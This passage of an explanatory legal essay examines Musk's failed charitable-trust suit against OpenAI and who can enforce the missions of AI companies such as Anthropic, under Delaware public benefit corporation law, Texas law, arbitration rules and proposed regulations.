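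Musk's main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the purpose he had named. Under California law, a trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a donor who intends to create one. A gift to a hospital for medical research qualifies, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor's condition can create a trust even if it only requires a charity to stay as it is. She left for trial whether Musk had set any conditions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that he had donated without any.

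OpenAI (2025) had also argued that Musk lacked standing, partly because he had not given it the money directly. Some of his money passed through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money but usually follow the donor's advice. Until 1964, only the state attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, while trying to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases to let Musk sue. Other courts need not follow her ruling, but it gives future donors a detailed argument.

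The worry about harassing lawsuits applies to Musk too, because he owned a rival AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. But Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) puts the damages he sought at $150 billion, while The Decoder gives $134 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

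Musk dropped his fraud claims against OpenAI and Altman just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left the trust claim and a claim for unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI break the trust. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Microsoft pointed out that in each investment contract, OpenAI had assured it that the deal would not breach any obligation to others. If courts accept claims like this one, investors will have a reason to check what a founder has already promised.

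OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever, and its lawyers said Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure, on condition that he control it. They also argued that he had sued too late. He filed in August 2024, and he had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the other. The trust claim was therefore too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021, and the cutoff for the other claim was August 2022.

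There was a good deal of evidence that Musk knew OpenAI was changing. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. Musk argued that the change had been gradual and that OpenAI had hidden how far it went. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how the profit cap worked, or that the nonprofit had transferred all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary. OpenAI testified that under the cap, investors could receive "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit got its share.

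On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

A claim filed after the deadline fails even if every allegation is true, so the merits of Musk's case remain undecided. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved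 improperly by hiring away its staff.

The verdict shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company abandons in stages. A donor who sues at the first small step may have little to complain of, but waiting until the breach is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue. A written deadline for the company to keep its promise avoids much of this difficulty.

Musk said he would appeal, and by 26 May his lawyers were preparing for both the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on competition law (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could show she applied the wrong legal test, but even then the likely result would be a new trial.

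The verdict does not bind California's attorney general, who was not a party to the case. State law generally gives that office ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

### Who can sue over a public benefit corporation's mission

Because Anthropic was never a charity, anyone who thinks it has neglected its mission would need to rely on its directors' duty to balance profit against that mission. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires the directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but they owe members of the public no duty because of the mission or those interests. A customer who depends on Claude therefore cannot sue over how the directors strike this balance, but might have a claim under other laws.

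Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million on the day they sue. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, they would need

$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

A group of 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. Before the listing, shareholders needed the full 2%, which would have been worth about $22 billion at the offering price. The listing gave Anthropic's founders a majority of the general vote, but it also made it much easier for shareholders to take the company's directors to court. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders still need 2%, or about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation that OPB reported in May.

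Under this threshold, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably couldn't sue over the mission it exists to protect unless it owned other shares or joined with investors. The trust's Class T stock carries no claim on profits, so it probably has little or no market value.

The minimum stake for shareholders of public benefit corporations applies only to suits over the balancing duty. Open Casebook explains that shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum stake to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the public benefit corporation minimum only to derivative suits, but the current text applies it to any suit over the balancing duty.

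A plaintiff with enough shares can sue, but winning is much harder. Courts treat directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, they had no conflict of interest, and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. If Anthropic's board read a report that warned against releasing a model, discussed it for an afternoon and released the model anyway, the discussion would help show that the decision was informed. The directors' own shares would not normally count as a conflict, even if the release made them richer. A plaintiff would have a better chance if the board had never asked about the risk.

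A successful plaintiff might not win any money either. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance these interests have not acted disloyally or in bad faith under the rules on directors' liability, and Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for most other breaches. Variant says a court could only order the company to change course. The statute does not state that limit, but such an order would often be the most useful remedy.

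According to Variant, no court has yet held a company to its public benefit mission, although the first benefit corporation law dates from 2010. Variant cites a 2024 review that found that only four listed Delaware public benefit corporations had faced shareholder suits, none over the balancing duty. It also counts Musk's case as an attempt to enforce such a mission, but he sued over a charitable trust.

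The public benefit corporation has been more useful as protection for directors who want to put a mission ahead of profit. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders had used to protect the company's culture from a minority shareholder, eBay. Craigslist was an ordinary company, and directors of a public benefit corporation could defend a similar decision more easily. But the protection may not last. xAI became a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024.

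### Texas law and arbitration

Texas allows companies to set a much higher threshold for derivative suits. Under Senate Bill 29, passed in 2025, a listed company can require plaintiffs to own up to 3% of its shares, without offering a lower dollar threshold as an alternative. For a company worth as much as Anthropic at its offering, 3% would be about $33 billion of stock. SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, had about 13.6 billion shares in October, so its maximum threshold would be about 407 million shares. The threshold can apply to any derivative suit, including one that accuses a founder of taking the company's money.

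The same law presumes that directors of listed companies acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A plaintiff has to overcome that presumption with specific facts, which can be hard to find before a court orders the company to hand over documents.

An arbitration clause moves a dispute from a public court to a private decision-maker. These clauses often bar people from combining their claims, so a shareholder who lost $2,000 might have to pay for the whole case. Arbitration seldom sets a precedent, and outsiders may learn little about what happened. Brockman's notes, by contrast, became public because Musk sued in open court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its long-standing resistance to these clauses in September 2025, and SpaceX's rules keep arbitration as a fallback. Delaware law still bars a company's charter from keeping shareholders' claims about its internal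 affairs out of the state's courts, so Anthropic could not use its charter to send claims about its mission to arbitration.

Companies defend these limits by arguing that shareholders with tiny stakes bring weak cases to extract a settlement, much of which goes to their lawyers. This does happen, and a modest minimum holding would discourage it. But a $33 billion threshold would also exclude nearly everyone with a strong case.

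### Enforcers without shares

Trustees with voting power can act faster than a court because they can replace a director without proving a breach. But if they lose their position, they may have to sue to get it back, as the dispute over Ben & Jerry's independent directors shows.

A contract partner can sue over a clearly written term, but usually only to protect its own business. Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated their terms several times, and Google has little reason to complain if Anthropic puts revenue ahead of caution. A large customer could negotiate a term more useful to the public, such as the right to end its contract without penalty if Anthropic's trust loses its power to elect directors.

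Token holders are often in a weaker position to enforce such a promise. Suppose someone bought Bittensor's token because a founder had said that no single person controlled the network. To recover money in court, the buyer would typically have to prove who made the statement, that it was false and that it caused the loss. Those facts are in dispute. Buying a token on an exchange also usually creates no contract with the founder. Token holders can vote or start a fork, but both require the support of many others.

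Users' rights usually come from terms of service that the company wrote and can change. California's law on unfair business practices lets private individuals sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's attorney general does not have to meet that condition and is already using the law against OpenAI. For most users, persuading a public official to act is therefore more realistic than suing.

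### Before and after a deal

Public officials had the most leverage over OpenAI before it completed its restructuring in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) reports that OpenAI had expected a fairly simple conversion until Musk, former employees and nonprofit leaders turned to courts and regulators. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained their terms without having to prove a breach, because they could threaten to object and delay put billions of dollars of investment at risk.

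Musk asked the court to block the conversion during the same period, which required him to show that he was likely to win. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed. She offered an expedited trial that autumn because an unlawful conversion could harm the public. The trial took place in April and May 2026, about six months after OpenAI completed the conversion.

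By then, undoing the structure would have been very disruptive. Employees and investors other than Microsoft owned 47% of the company, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, and many of them had promised Musk nothing. Microsoft alone had invested more than 350 times as much as Musk had donated. A court could still have ordered a payment to the charity or removed a director. Either would have harmed investors less than dismantling the company, but a late payment would not have restored the nonprofit's control.

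Pennsylvania's attorney general also acted before a sale closed. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls Hershey wanted to sell the chocolate company to diversify its investments. According to Variant, no shareholder vote stood in the way, but the attorney general sued to block the sale. The trust still controls Hershey.

Founders can sometimes avoid needing approval. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer and public benefit corporation. Inflection survived and kept its mission statement, but it lost most of the people who could carry it out, and no independent body had the power to object.

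### Could law replace pledges?

All these enforcers rely on rules that founders have accepted or can often change. A law could instead require companies to share control or let users leave, whether or not a founder had promised anything. A regulator could enforce that law, and the founder could not amend it.

One option is to make sunset clauses compulsory. India requires founders' extra votes in listed companies to end after five years, with one possible extension of up to five more. Britain dropped a five-year limit on founders' extra votes in 2024 to help attract listings. Its decision illustrates the common objection that founders can avoid such rules by listing in another country or by staying private, in which case outsiders learn less about them.

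A sunset clause might also achieve less than its supporters expect. If Musk's SpaceX shares each carried one vote, he would still have about 45% of the votes, enough for a majority of those cast whenever less than about 82% of the other shares voted. At Anthropic, a law that ended every special class of share would abolish the trust's power to elect directors along with the founders' majority. Lawmakers would have to distinguish shares that protect a founder from shares that protect a mission, and founders would have a strong incentive to claim that their own shares protect a mission.

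Another option is to make it easier for customers to leave. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and it is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Under such a duty, founders keep control but have less power over customers, who can leave if they dislike a decision. It would also help users whom no charter protects, since they can move without proving that anyone broke a promise.

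Opponents argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small providers, and that forcing systems to exchange data creates new security risks. The security objection is particularly serious for World, because moving people's credentials to a rival network could expose sensitive data about them. A right to switch suppliers helps only if another supplier has spare capacity. A law could require Google to hand over all of Anthropic's data, but Anthropic would still need somewhere else to run Claude.
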